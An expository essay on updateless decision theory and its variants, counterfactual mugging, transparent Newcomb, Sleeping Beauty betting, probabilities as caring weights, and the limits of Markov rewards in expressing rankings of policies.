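Dai calls the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and doesn't explain how it works. In effect, this module contains the agent's supposition rule, and it faces the same difficulty as functional decision theory. S will return only one output on input X, so to evaluate any other output, the agent must suppose something mathematically false.

Dai presents the module as a placeholder for a solution nobody had yet found. Maximising expected utility is also a placeholder, because it may not be the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Dai also leaves open how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

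Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, review two attempts to fill the gap. One uses a diagram of the world in which a single node stands for the agent's algorithm. To evaluate a policy, the agent sets that node to the policy and traces the effects through the diagram. Drawing the diagram requires recognising the same algorithm when it appears in another programming language, and working out how it relates to a predictor who has only a rough model of it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to do this from a molecule-level description of the world.

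The other attempt relies on proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through its policies and looks for a proof, in a standard formal theory of arithmetic, that adopting the policy would lead to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

Suppose a blackmailer has a virus that would cost a trading program $150 million, and will release it only if he predicts that the program would pay $100 million to disarm it. He predicts perfectly. The program refuses to pay, because there is a proof that refusing leads to its best outcome, which is to lose nothing. No such proof exists for paying, since the blackmailer would foresee the payment and release the virus.

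This method can fail badly because, in logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. Suppose a program always returns "low", where "high" yields 3, "medium" yields 2 and "low" yields 1. Using arithmetic, one can prove that the program doesn't return "medium", and therefore also that if it returns "medium", it gets 3. The search may then pick "medium" as the best policy. An agent evaluating its own choice avoids this problem. If it could prove that it would not adopt some policy, it would find a proof that the policy leads to the best outcome and adopt it, contradicting the original proof. Even so, the method only works where a policy's outcome is provable, which it usually isn't for an agent that faces chance events.

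In the later *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski suggests choosing a policy using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The agent runs logical induction for a short time and uses the early probabilities to choose a policy that specifies how to respond to whatever the agent works out later. As the title implies, Demski doesn't think this solves every problem.

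### Paying for a coin toss that has already happened

Dai's first example, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), is simple enough that the missing module causes little trouble. Omega, an honest being that is very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about the game when Omega announces that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

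Dai turns this into a short program that takes the result of the toss as its input. In Dai's version, heads is the bad result. The agent starts with a balance of $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The agent's utility is the average of its final balances in the two runs. If Omega predicts perfectly, the figures are:

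| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

UDT1 therefore pays. An agent that has updated on seeing heads gives no weight to the tails column, so it compares paying $0 with paying $100 and refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would have preferred to be one that pays, because the average outcome of paying is $4,950 higher.

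Omega's predictions don't need to be anywhere near perfect for paying to be the better policy. Let *p* be the chance that Omega predicts payment if the agent's policy is to pay, and *q* the chance that it predicts payment if the policy is to refuse. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000*p* and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000*q*, so paying is better whenever *p* exceeds *q* by more than one percentage point.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. The agent can't bind itself in advance, because it doesn't know about the game until the coin has landed. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost all of the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics describe, so few of the agent's counterparts there win the prize. One reader objected that paying $100 after the toss can't raise the chance of getting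 $10,000. Another replied that Omega might just as easily have told the agent that it had missed out on $10,000 because it would have refused to pay. Anyone told that would wish they were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when asked.

Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that an agent that chooses policies never does worse than one that always acts on its latest beliefs, and sometimes does better. Their reason is that acting on its latest beliefs is one of the policies the first agent can choose, while the second agent can't imitate every policy. This is correct if "better" refers to the average calculated before the observation. But someone who thinks an agent should care only about worlds that it still believes possible can agree with the calculation and still keep the $100. The two sides disagree about whether the tails run should still count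 once the agent knows that the coin landed heads. In Dai's theory it does, because U gives it weight and no step in the algorithm removes that weight.

The case for paying also depends on which other worlds the agent gives weight to. A reader of Nesov's essay invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability *r* and otherwise play Omega's game. A policy of paying Omega gains $4,950 × (1 − *r*) on average, and a policy of refusing gains $10,000 × *r*, so refusing is better if *r* is above about 33%. Other readers pointed out that an agent facing Omega has far more reason to believe in Omega than in No-mega. That seems right, but it is a claim about the agent's starting weights, which the theory takes as given.

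### Where updating comes back

An agent that never updated in any sense would be useless, since it could not learn from a sensor or a textbook. Dai's second example shows how an agent that chooses a whole policy at once can still learn. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one by one without putting any back, and before each draw the agent gives a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. A probability of 1 for that colour scores 0, and a probability of one half scores −1.

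The world program takes a number that fixes the order of the balls, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Before each draw, the program runs S on the list of colours drawn so far. A policy here is a function from such lists to probabilities, and the agent wants the highest average score over all the orders.

Consider what S should return when the list contains a single red ball, and call that answer *a*. Half of the orders begin with a white ball. They never give S this input, so *a* has no effect on them. Among the orders that begin with a red ball, the second ball is red in 4/9 of cases and white in 5/9. The part of the average score that depends on *a* is therefore

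½ × [4/9 × log *a* + 5/9 × log(1 − *a*)]

which is highest when *a* = 4/9. A Bayesian gets the same answer by discarding the orders that begin with white and noting that four of the nine remaining balls are red. Dai's agent keeps the discarded orders, but all they do is put the factor of ½ in front, and multiplying by ½ doesn't move the maximum.

The same reasoning applies to every other list, so the best policy is always to state the proportion of red balls left in the urn. In Dai's sample run, the first four balls were red, red, white and white, and the agent answered 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and 0.429 before those draws. Its total score over the ten draws was about −7.98. This policy gets the same total whatever the order, because it gives each of the 252 possible colour sequences a probability of 1/252. An agent that ignored the draws and always answered one half would score −10.

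In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) used a similar idea to defend ordinary updating. They score an agent's beliefs by an "epistemic utility" that depends on what is true and on how confident the agent is in each possibility. They then compare rules for responding to evidence by their expected score. Under certain conditions, the standard Bayesian rule scores higher than any other. Seen this way, updating is itself a policy that an agent can have a reason to choose.

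The reason does not hold in the counterfactual mugging, because the balance at the end of the tails run in Dai's program depends on what S would return for the input "heads", which S never gets in that run. In the urn case, what S would say after a red ball does not affect the orders that begin with white. If Omega based its decision on something unrelated to S, the tails run would add the same amount to both policies, and the updateless agent would refuse to pay.

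### Two copies that must differ

The formula for UDT1 compares outputs for the one input the agent has received. Dai had described the theory as if this were the same as finding the best complete policy. The urn example included a shortcut that tested whole policies by generating random functions from lists of colours to predictions and keeping one with a high average score. In 2010 Dai found a case where choosing the best output for each input does not produce the best policy.

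Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

A copy that sees "1" and follows UDT1 has to work out what its returning A would imply about the other copy. If it concludes that the other copy would also return A, then by symmetry its returning B would imply that the other copy returns B, so both options appear to be worth nothing. If it concludes that the other copy would do the opposite, both options appear to be worth $10, and it has to break the tie, perhaps by choosing the first letter of the alphabet. The other copy reasons and breaks the tie in the same way, so both return A and get nothing.

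To deal with this, a UDT1.1 agent first ignores its input. It lists every function from inputs to outputs that it might be carrying out, four in this example, and evaluates each one as a whole.

| If the number is 1 | If the number is 2 | Payment to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two functions still tie for best, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same code on the same list and so choose the same function, say the one that returns A for 1 and B for 2. Each copy looks at its number only after making this choice, then returns the matching letter.

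In McAllister's notation, M now takes a function *f* in place of a single input and output. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the algorithm carried out *f*. The agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

for each function it might be carrying out, finds the function *f*\* with the highest value, and returns *f*\*(X). Once it has found *f*\*, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

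A designer could instead make UDT1 succeed in this example by giving it a mathematical intuition module that is certain copy 2 will return B. Copy 1 would then choose A for a good reason. But the designer would have built in the answer, whereas a general-purpose module would have to reach it through reasoning that treats the two copies alike.

The problem can also arise without ties. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets the money only if it would have made the same choice after the opposite result. If it expects that it would have chosen $10 after the other result, it does best to choose $10 now. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 essay on the history of the theory, explains such failures by treating the agent's possible selves as players in a game. The players all want the same thing, but they can still reach a position where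 no player gains by changing its move alone, even though a joint change would help them all. UDT1.1 compares "always $10" with "always $20" directly and picks the second.

Choosing among overall policies is older than Dai's theory. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who recommended it in 1994. They say it looks strange from the inside, because the agent ignores its own observation until it has decided how it would respond to every possible one. They justify this by the presence of predictors. The blackmailer forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the virus, so the agent has to choose a response that does well whether it is facing the virus or only a prediction about it.

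The correction doesn't extend easily to agents that differ. The two copies succeed because they have identical code and preferences, so each can rely on the other to choose the same function. Agents with different goals have no shared ranking of functions. Dai thought the example made it less likely that reasoning about logical connections could produce fair cooperation between such agents, because it had failed to coordinate an agent with its own copy.

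In 2011 Dai drafted another version in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. The agent chooses a program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. In Dai's example, each copy could turn itself into a program that returns A for 1 and B otherwise. This works only if each copy's mathematical intuition treats that copy's change as making the other copy more likely to make the same change. This version doesn't need a built-in instruction to set the input aside, but Dai introduced the draft by saying that it was no longer very satisfying.

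UDT1.1 also requires an impossible amount of computation. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no choices, with one yes-or-no observation between each choice and the next. If each choice can depend only on the observations so far, the agent has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01* argues that no shortcut works in general, because for any policy there could be an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes all the others. Evaluating the policies also requires knowing how the environment would respond to each one. The essay argues that the theory is updateless only because someone has put all this information into the problem before the agent starts.

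### What the theory ranks

UDT1.1 ranks the available policies by giving each one a number, but it calculates that ranking from state-based preferences. Those preferences are in U, which compares execution histories, and the agent needs M to get from them to a ranking of policies. In the greenhouse example, U corresponds to the utilities for watered and unwatered beds, and EU corresponds to the last column in the table of policies.

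Two agents can therefore value the same things and still rank policies in opposite ways. Suppose both want the highest average balance in the counterfactual mugging. One believes Omega predicts perfectly, so it values paying at $5,050 and refusing at $100. The other believes Omega makes its prediction by tossing a second coin, so it values paying at $2,550 and refusing at $2,600. In Dai's theory, the agents want the same thing but disagree about Omega. If the policy ranking were basic, we could say only that their preferences differ.

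Choosing among complete policies doesn't settle which one to choose, because the supposition rule can also reverse their ranking. In a discussion below the 2009 essay, Dai considered an agent that acts on a lookup table, which is a policy written out in full, with an entry for every input the agent might receive. The agent's creator fills in the table using his own decision theory. Suppose the creator is a causal decision theorist and Omega made its prediction before he began. He will reason that nothing in the table can affect the prediction and will enter "refuse".

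McAllister's *UDT agents as deontologists* (2010) comes closer to dropping preferences over worlds. McAllister asks what an agent could be thinking as it hands Omega the $100. On the usual interpretation, the agent cares about all the possible worlds in proportion to how probable they seemed to its builders, and does not come to care more about the one that turns out to be actual. McAllister suggests that the agent might instead believe the other worlds are impossible, as an ordinary observer would, and care only about whether its act is right. An act is right if it maximises a fixed function that the builders installed. The calculation still includes figures for the tails run, but the agent treats them as part of the definition of rightness and not as expressing any belief.

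On this interpretation the agent loses $100 but gives up nothing it cares about. McAllister notes the odd consequence that if Omega demanded utility instead of money, the agent could not hand any over, because doing the right thing always gives it all the utility it could have had. A reader objected that this description fits any agent, since one can always define "right" as whatever the agent's algorithm picks. McAllister had offered the interpretation only as a way of making sense of the agent, and it explains little if it fits every agent. The builders still had to decide which function to install, and McAllister argues that they would choose this one because it maximises the utility they expect to receive.

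## The argument that beliefs, values and decision rule are one ranking

UDT1.1 combines everything the agent believes and wants into one number for each policy, then acts on the policy with the highest number. An argument for treating this ranking of policies as basic starts from that last step.

1. An agent's policy fixes what it does in every situation it could meet.
2. Its beliefs, values and supposition rule affect its behaviour only through the ranking of policies they produce.
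3. Different combinations of beliefs, values and supposition rule can produce the same ranking.
4. So the ranking is the basic fact about the agent's preferences, and each combination is only a way of describing it.

Much of the material for this argument comes from essays that Dai wrote in 2009.

### How much of a ranking shows in behaviour

The claim that a policy fixes behaviour is nearly true by definition. Two agents with the same policy act alike in every situation. If an agent sometimes chooses at random, its policy must assign probabilities to actions, but the claim still holds.

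However, behaviour depends only on the top of the ranking. The greenhouse controller's four policies can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, six of which put "follow the sensor" first. Controllers with those six rankings behave identically. If facts about preference have to make a difference to behaviour, the order of the other three policies isn't a fact about preference either, and the argument leaves a single policy instead of a ranking.

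A defender can reply that the lower places in the ranking describe what the agent would do with fewer options. If the sensor jams on one reading, the controller can only water always or never, and "always water" ranks higher. This reply is fair, but someone who thinks beliefs are real can make a similar one, because a belief also affects what an agent would do in other circumstances.

UDT1.1 fits the second premise because Dai designed it to. Updateful agents fit it less well. In the counterfactual mugging, an updateful agent's initial beliefs and values produce a ranking with "pay" first, but the agent refuses when asked to pay. A theorist can still write down a ranking with "refuse" first, but only by working out what the agent would choose after each observation, and the agent itself never uses that ranking to decide anything.

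Some philosophers would reject the second premise's exclusive focus on behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as being as much a theory of beliefs and desires as a theory of choice, concerned with how these attitudes fit together.

The two greenhouse controllers already support the third premise for beliefs and values. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai reports a related observation by Nesov, that two probability functions can replace a probability function and a utility function. Suppose two worlds are equally likely and have utilities of 3 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 1.5 and 0.5, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives ¾ and ¼. Two lists now represent the agent's preferences, (½, ½) and (¾, ¼), and both have the form of probabilities. Dividing the second list by the first recovers the 3-to-1 ratio of the utilities.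 Dai adds that one can mix the two lists until it is no longer clear which represents beliefs and which values.

Dai wondered why people nevertheless have the particular split that they do. The discussion below the essay contains two tentative answers, which would make the split useful even if a rational mind could do without it. The first is that an agent with one probability function and one utility function has half as much updating to do as an agent with two probability functions. The second is that people who start from the same probabilities can tell each other their conclusions without sharing all their evidence.

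### When preferences split and when they don't

Dai's utility function U covers a whole list of execution histories. Whether it splits into probabilities and utilities depends on a condition called independence, which requires that an agent's preferences about one possible world stay the same whatever happens in another. Suppose A and B could happen in one world, and C and D in another. An agent who prefers A with C to B with C must then also prefer A with D to B with D.

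When independence holds, and the ranking also meets some technical conditions, U is a sum with one term for each world:

U(E₁, E₂, …) = p₁u₁(E₁) + p₂u₂(E₂) + …

Here E₁ is the execution history of the first world program, p₁ is its probability and u₁ is a utility function for that world. As in Savage's theorem, the ranking determines only the product of each world's probability and utility function, unless one assumes that a prize is worth the same in every world.

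Dai says in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that without independence, only the joint function U remains. This can happen with a preference about fruit. Someone tosses a coin and gives the agent one piece of fruit, and which fruit it gets may depend on the result.

| Fruit if heads | Fruit if tails | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Orange | 1 |
| Orange | Apple | 1 |
| Apple | Apple | 0 |
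| Orange | Orange | 0 |

This agent wants the two possible worlds to contain different fruit. She wants an apple on heads if she would get an orange on tails, and an orange on heads if she would get an apple on tails. To fit the first and third rows, a sum with a separate term for each world would have to make an orange on tails worth more than an apple on tails. To fit the second and fourth, it would have to make the orange worth less. These requirements contradict each other whatever the probability of heads.

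Dai's original example offered a choice between a transparent box with an apple, a transparent box with an orange, and an opaque box whose contents depended on a coin toss. Dai first thought independence ruled out choosing the opaque box, but later noticed that someone might prefer apples if the coin lands heads and oranges if it lands tails, and the opaque box might match those tastes. Independence rules out only the pattern in the table, where the opaque box and a box with the opposite contents are both better than either transparent one.

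A reader proposed a simpler counterexample to independence. A Nintendo is better than a PlayStation if you have a Nintendo game, and worse if you have a PlayStation game. Dai replied that the console and the game are in the same world, so an ordinary utility function can give a high value to worlds where they match. Independence concerns only combinations of events in different worlds.

The fruit agent's preferences may be strange, but they aren't circular, because her ranking of the four rows is complete and transitive. Dai thinks a trader can drain an agent's money through a series of exchanges only if the agent's preferences are circular. The usual argument for independence, which Dai states in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), is instead that if only one possible world is real, there is no reason for events in the others to affect what one wants in it.

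This defence is weaker if several of the alternatives are real. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about one's own place in the world, such as which of two copies one is. Both copies exist, so an agent could reasonably want them to read different books so that together they learn more. Dai thinks independence definitely doesn't apply to indexical uncertainty. Someone who thinks every possible world is real could say the same about the two results of a coin toss.

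In Dai's theory, the fruit agent has no separate belief about which world is real, but she still needs probabilities for what each world program would do, and those aren't part of U. The theory therefore merges beliefs about which world is real with values, but keeps beliefs about mathematics separate.

### Probability as a measure of caring

If U is basic and the probabilities are only factors in its terms, they may not represent beliefs. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds and compares four accounts of what the weights mean.

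| Which worlds are real | What the weight measures | Dai's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief about which world is real | Which world is real seems arbitrary, and since most possible worlds are lifeless, we would be very lucky to be alive |
| All of them | Belief about which world one is in | Before any observation, no world seems likelier than another, but the weights can't all be equal |
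| All of them, to different degrees | How real each world is | Which worlds are more real seems arbitrary |
| All of them | How much one cares about each world | Which worlds one cares about more seems arbitrary |

The weights can't all be equal if there are infinitely many worlds, because equal weights would then add up to either zero or infinity.

Dai's main worry about all four accounts is arbitrariness. An agent's starting weights are supposed to represent complete ignorance, but any set of weights favours some worlds over others. For example, one popular proposal is to feed random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and weight each world by the chance that the machine's output describes it. Different machines produce different weights, so someone has to pick a machine before there is any evidence to guide the choice. Saying that evolution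 gave us our starting weights doesn't help much, because if evolution works roughly like learning from evidence, it needed starting weights too.

Dai leans towards the last account because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. On this account, the weights are caring weights, which measure how much the agent cares about what happens in each world. A large weight on a world doesn't mean the agent wants that world to be the actual one. Someone who gives nine tenths of her weight to worlds where it rains tomorrow would rather receive £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry, but she may still hope for a dry day.

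A reader objected that if nothing makes one set of weights correct, people might as well put all their weight on worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people can't simply choose what they care about, which is also why nobody makes themselves happy by deciding to assign infinite utility to everything. The reader answered that things go well by default in infinitely many worlds, and saw no obvious reason to worry about the others. The reply was a thought experiment. Suppose you had a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. Would you put your savings into lottery tickets? If not, you probably already care more about worlds with simple laws, where lottery tickets are a bad investment.

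The reader conceded that this was a good point. It suggests that most people's caring weights are close to ordinary probabilities, so adopting Dai's account wouldn't much change how they act. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to have those weights or explain in what sense a person with very different weights would be mistaken.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

David Matolcsi comes to a similar view by thinking about bets in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). He thinks calling probabilities subjective is not enough, because a friend who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room seems to be wrong in some important sense. So he tries defining a person's probability for an event as the odds at which she would be equally willing to bet on either side. Someone who would bet on rain at 30% but not at 40%, and is indifferent at 37%, gives rain a probability of 37%.

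He tests this definition on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Some say 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

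Suppose that at each waking she can take a bet that pays $2 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. After heads she takes the bet once and gains $2. After tails she takes it twice and loses $2. On average she gains nothing, so she is indifferent to the bet, whose odds correspond to a 1/3 probability of heads.

But the value of money can depend on the event. An offer of $10 in the event of hyperinflation isn't worth much, even to someone who thinks hyperinflation is likely. Matolcsi therefore replaces the money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty chooses between two offers. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads. The other gives her a piece if a random number between 0 and 1, generated afresh each time, is below *p*. Her probability of heads is the value of *p* at which she doesn't mind which offer she gets.

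That value depends on what she thinks of eating two identical pieces of chocolate and forgetting both. If two forgotten pieces are worth twice as much as one, the offer based on the coin is worth ½ a piece on average, and the other offer is worth ½ × *p* + ½ × 2*p*. The two offers are worth the same when *p* = 1/3.

But she might think that repeating an identical experience adds nothing. What matters after tails is then whether she gets at least one piece, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)². She is indifferent when

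½ = ½ × *p* + ½ × [1 − (1 − *p*)²]

which simplifies to *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is *p* = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If a second piece adds half as much value as the first, the answer is 3 − √7, or about 0.354. Matolcsi's own intuition is that two pieces are somewhat better than one but not twice as good.

Suppose two Beauties disagree about the value of the second piece, and the generator is set to 0.36. The one who values the second piece in full chooses the generator, and the one who thinks it adds nothing chooses the coin. An observer who infers probabilities from bets would conclude that they disagree about the coin, though they differ only in their values. Each has a clear ranking of the two policies, "always choose the coin" and "always choose the generator".

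This is a strong objection to defining probabilities by bets, but it doesn't eliminate probabilities. Both Beauties used a probability of ½ for the toss and *p* for the generator. The difference was in how many wakings counted, and for how much.

A reader suggested that Matolcsi could avoid the problem by making the prize a fixed amount of utility. Matolcsi's essay considers a similar prize, a new happy planet so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. He thinks Beauty's answer is then 1/3 again. But if the question is whether we live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. Matolcsi still uses probabilities for ordinary questions like whether to take an umbrella. When a question involves copies or simulations, he instead asks which action would lead to a better world according to his values.

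### How far Matolcsi's synthesis ranks policies

Matolcsi still needs weights to compare actions across many possible worlds. In the last essay of the sequence, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he proposes a framework called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. The agent has a collection of distributions that each spread importance differently over worlds and moments. One distribution might cover every point in the universe's space and time, with importance falling by 1% every billion years. Each distribution is weighted by how much the agent cares about it.

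The value available from each distribution has an upper limit. If the distribution just described has a weight of 2%, filling the universe with joy would satisfy 2% of the agent's goals, and learning that there are a hundred times as many stars as it thought doesn't raise this to 200%. The limit prevents a small chance of an infinite reward from outweighing everything else.

To evaluate a decision, the agent considers every decision in these worlds that is logically correlated with it, meaning that they would go the same way for the same reasons. It adds up their consequences, weighted by the distributions, and picks the option with the highest total. The agent therefore scores one group of correlated decisions at a time, rather than ranking complete policies as in UDT1.1.

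Policies come up only in the comments, where a reader asked what it could mean to update on evidence without probabilities. Matolcsi gave the example of someone who cares about worlds full of dragons and also about worlds without them. A good policy for that person is to get a sword only after seeing a lot of dragons. If they see no dragons and carry no sword, they are following one branch of that policy. The reader concluded that the framework amounts to one big updateless policy.

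Matolcsi uses a calculation in the essay to show how this can have much the same effect as updating. He supposes that only 0.1% of his caring goes to distributions that favour worlds with simple mathematical laws, and the rest to distributions that favour other things, such as dramatic worlds. The world around him looks mathematically simple, so he could affect a dramatic world only through some strange connection, such as a god who recruits helpers from simple worlds. He gives such connections a weight of 0.1% and reduces that to a quarter because they are contrived. His influence through them is then about 99.9% × 0.1% × ¼, or 0.025%, compared with 0.1% through the simple worlds. So about 80% of his influence is on simple worlds, although they started with 0.1% of his caring. After further adjustments, he puts the figure at 99%.

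Matolcsi says the numbers are made up and the conclusion feels roughly right. He also worries that in many puzzles he could adjust the weights until he got the answer he wanted.

His framework treats what others would call prior beliefs as values, but keeps them separate from the utility function. In the comments, he explains that happiness belongs in the utility function, while the weights determine whose happiness counts for more. Weighting worlds by their happiness would mean caring most about improving the worlds that are already happiest. So the framework supports reading probabilities as how much an agent cares about each world, but not the stronger claim that an agent's preferences are only a policy ranking.

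### Three questions inside a decision rule

The argument also treats the decision rule as part of the description. A decision rule needs three separate things: a way to score a prospect (a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities), a supposition rule that determines which prospect belongs to each option, and a way to settle how choices made at different times fit together.

Expected utility is the standard way to score a prospect, but the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes. One such rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability, instead of by the probability itself.

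An agent can also relate its earlier choices to later ones in several ways. It can decide at each moment without regard to its past or future choices. It can forecast what its later selves will do and plan around them. It can make a plan and stick to it. Or it can be updateless, which differs from sticking to a plan because an updateless agent pays in the counterfactual mugging even though it has no earlier plan to stick to.

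Suppose Omega's prize is $200 instead of $10,000. An updateless agent that maximises expected money and trusts Omega's predictions values paying at ½ × $200 − ½ × $100 = $50 and refusing at $0, so it pays. Changing any one of four things about this agent makes it refuse.

| What is different | Why the agent refuses |
|---|---|
| It decides afresh after seeing the coin | Paying now only loses $100 |
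| It squares the probabilities of improvements | Paying scores −100 + ¼ × 300 = −25 |
| It believes Omega predicts by tossing a second coin | Paying is worth $0 and refusing is worth $50 |
| It minds losing $100 more than it would enjoy gaining $200 | Paying has a negative expected utility |

All four of these agents refuse, so a ranking with "refuse" above "pay" fits each of them. The ranking doesn't show whether an agent refused because of its timing, its way of scoring prospects, its beliefs or its values. So the premise that different combinations can produce the same ranking holds for decision rules too, at least when there are only a few policies to compare.

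Changing only the supposition rule can also change the ranking. In a common variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if she expects that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the other box and its $1,000 behind. She is right 99% of the time. Two agents know all this, and each wants as much money as possible. Before deliberating, each thinks there is a 60% chance that the large box is full. Both compare complete policies after the predictor has acted but before they look at the boxes.

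| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Causal rule | Updateless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | Take both | $601,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | $600,600 | $10,010 |
| Take only the large box | Take both | $600,400 | $990,010 |
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | $600,000 | $990,000 |

The causal agent keeps the 60% fixed while it considers each policy, because nothing it does now can change what is in the box. The updateless agent lets the prediction vary with the policy. It puts the chance of a full box at 99% for policies that leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box, and at 1% for policies that don't. For this agent, the 60% reflects its uncertainty about which policy it will follow.

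The causal agent's best policy is to take both boxes whatever it sees. The updateless agent's best policy is to take both only if the large box is empty. The two agents have the same beliefs about the predictor and the same desire for money, and both maximise an expected value, but they rank the four policies differently.

### What follows for the argument

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that the ranking is basic. Several combinations of beliefs, values and decision rule may fit the same ranking, although only one of them produced it. For example, if a program stores its probabilities in one file and its utilities in another, an engineer can read the files to find out which probabilities and utilities it uses.

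The argument needs a further premise, that every fact about an agent's preferences makes a difference to its ranking. This is more plausible for an agent that acts on a lookup table listing an action for every input, since it may have no part that stores a belief or a value. It is less plausible for Dai's agent, which works out its ranking from a utility function and a mathematical intuition module. Beliefs and values are also far more compact than the ranking. With a second reading, the greenhouse controller has 1,024 policies to rank, but a few probabilities and utilities are enough to generate the whole order.

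Someone who accepts the further premise has to describe the dispute between decision theories differently. On this view, the two agents in front of the transparent boxes have different preferences, and each follows the policy it ranks highest. Neither is mistaken about how to pursue money, because the desire for money is only part of one way of describing an agent's ranking.

A causal theorist thinks it is irrational for an agent that wants only money to leave $1,000 behind when the contents of the boxes are already fixed. An updateless theorist thinks an agent with the same desire should rank policies in a way that makes a full box likely. Both are judging whether a ranking is right for an agent with certain beliefs and values, which makes sense only if those beliefs and values are facts separate from the ranking. This is close to Easwaran's complaint that the orthodox view leaves decision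 theory with no advice to give.

The dispute could continue as a question about which ranking designers should build into an agent. Asking which agent ends up richer on average would not settle it by itself, because the table of transparent boxes contains two sets of averages, and choosing between them requires a supposition rule.

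## What a policy ranking can express that rewards on states cannot

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, designers usually specify how the agent should rank policies indirectly, by writing a reward function that gives a number for each step the agent takes. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected total of these rewards covers everything people mean by goals and purposes. Since then researchers have found many rankings of policies that no reward function of the usual kind can produce. Only some of these rankings count against preferences over outcomes in general.

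### Why rewards fail for a robot in two corridors

The usual model is a Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. The agent observes the state and picks an action, and the state and action together fix the probability of each possible next state. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step, meaning the state, the action and the state that follows. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π is its expected discounted total,

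V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

and policies rank by their value from the starting state. Most of this research considers only policies that respond to the present state, which are simpler than functions from whole histories to actions.

Suppose a delivery robot alternates between two corridors, spending one step in each, and can keep left or right. The state is the corridor it is in. It starts in corridor 1, and the discount factor γ is ½. In corridor 1, the reward is *a* for keeping left and *b* for keeping right. In corridor 2, it is *c* for left and *d* for right. Rewards in corridor 1 arrive at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so their discounted weights sum to 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3. The weights for corridor 2 sum to ½ + ⅛ + … = 2/3.

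| Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 4/3 *a* + 2/3 *c* |
| Right | Right | 4/3 *b* + 2/3 *d* |
| Left | Right | 4/3 *a* + 2/3 *d* |
| Right | Left | 4/3 *b* + 2/3 *c* |

People in the building can get used to either side, but they want the robot to keep to the same side in both corridors. The top two policies are therefore acceptable and the bottom two are not. The values of the top two add up to 4/3 (*a* + *b*) + 2/3 (*c* + *d*), and so do the values of the bottom two. If each acceptable policy were worth more than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger than the second, so no choice of rewards can produce this ranking. A different discount factor would change the fractions, but the two sums would still be equal.

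*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with the same structure, in which the agent must act differently in the two states. Abel and colleagues proved that each of three ways to define a task allows tasks that no Markov reward function expresses. One of the three ways uses trajectories, records of the states and actions over a number of steps.

| What defines the task | Example that no Markov rewards express |
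|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Keep to the same side in both corridors |
| An ordering of policies | Left in both is best, then right in both, then left–right, then right–left |
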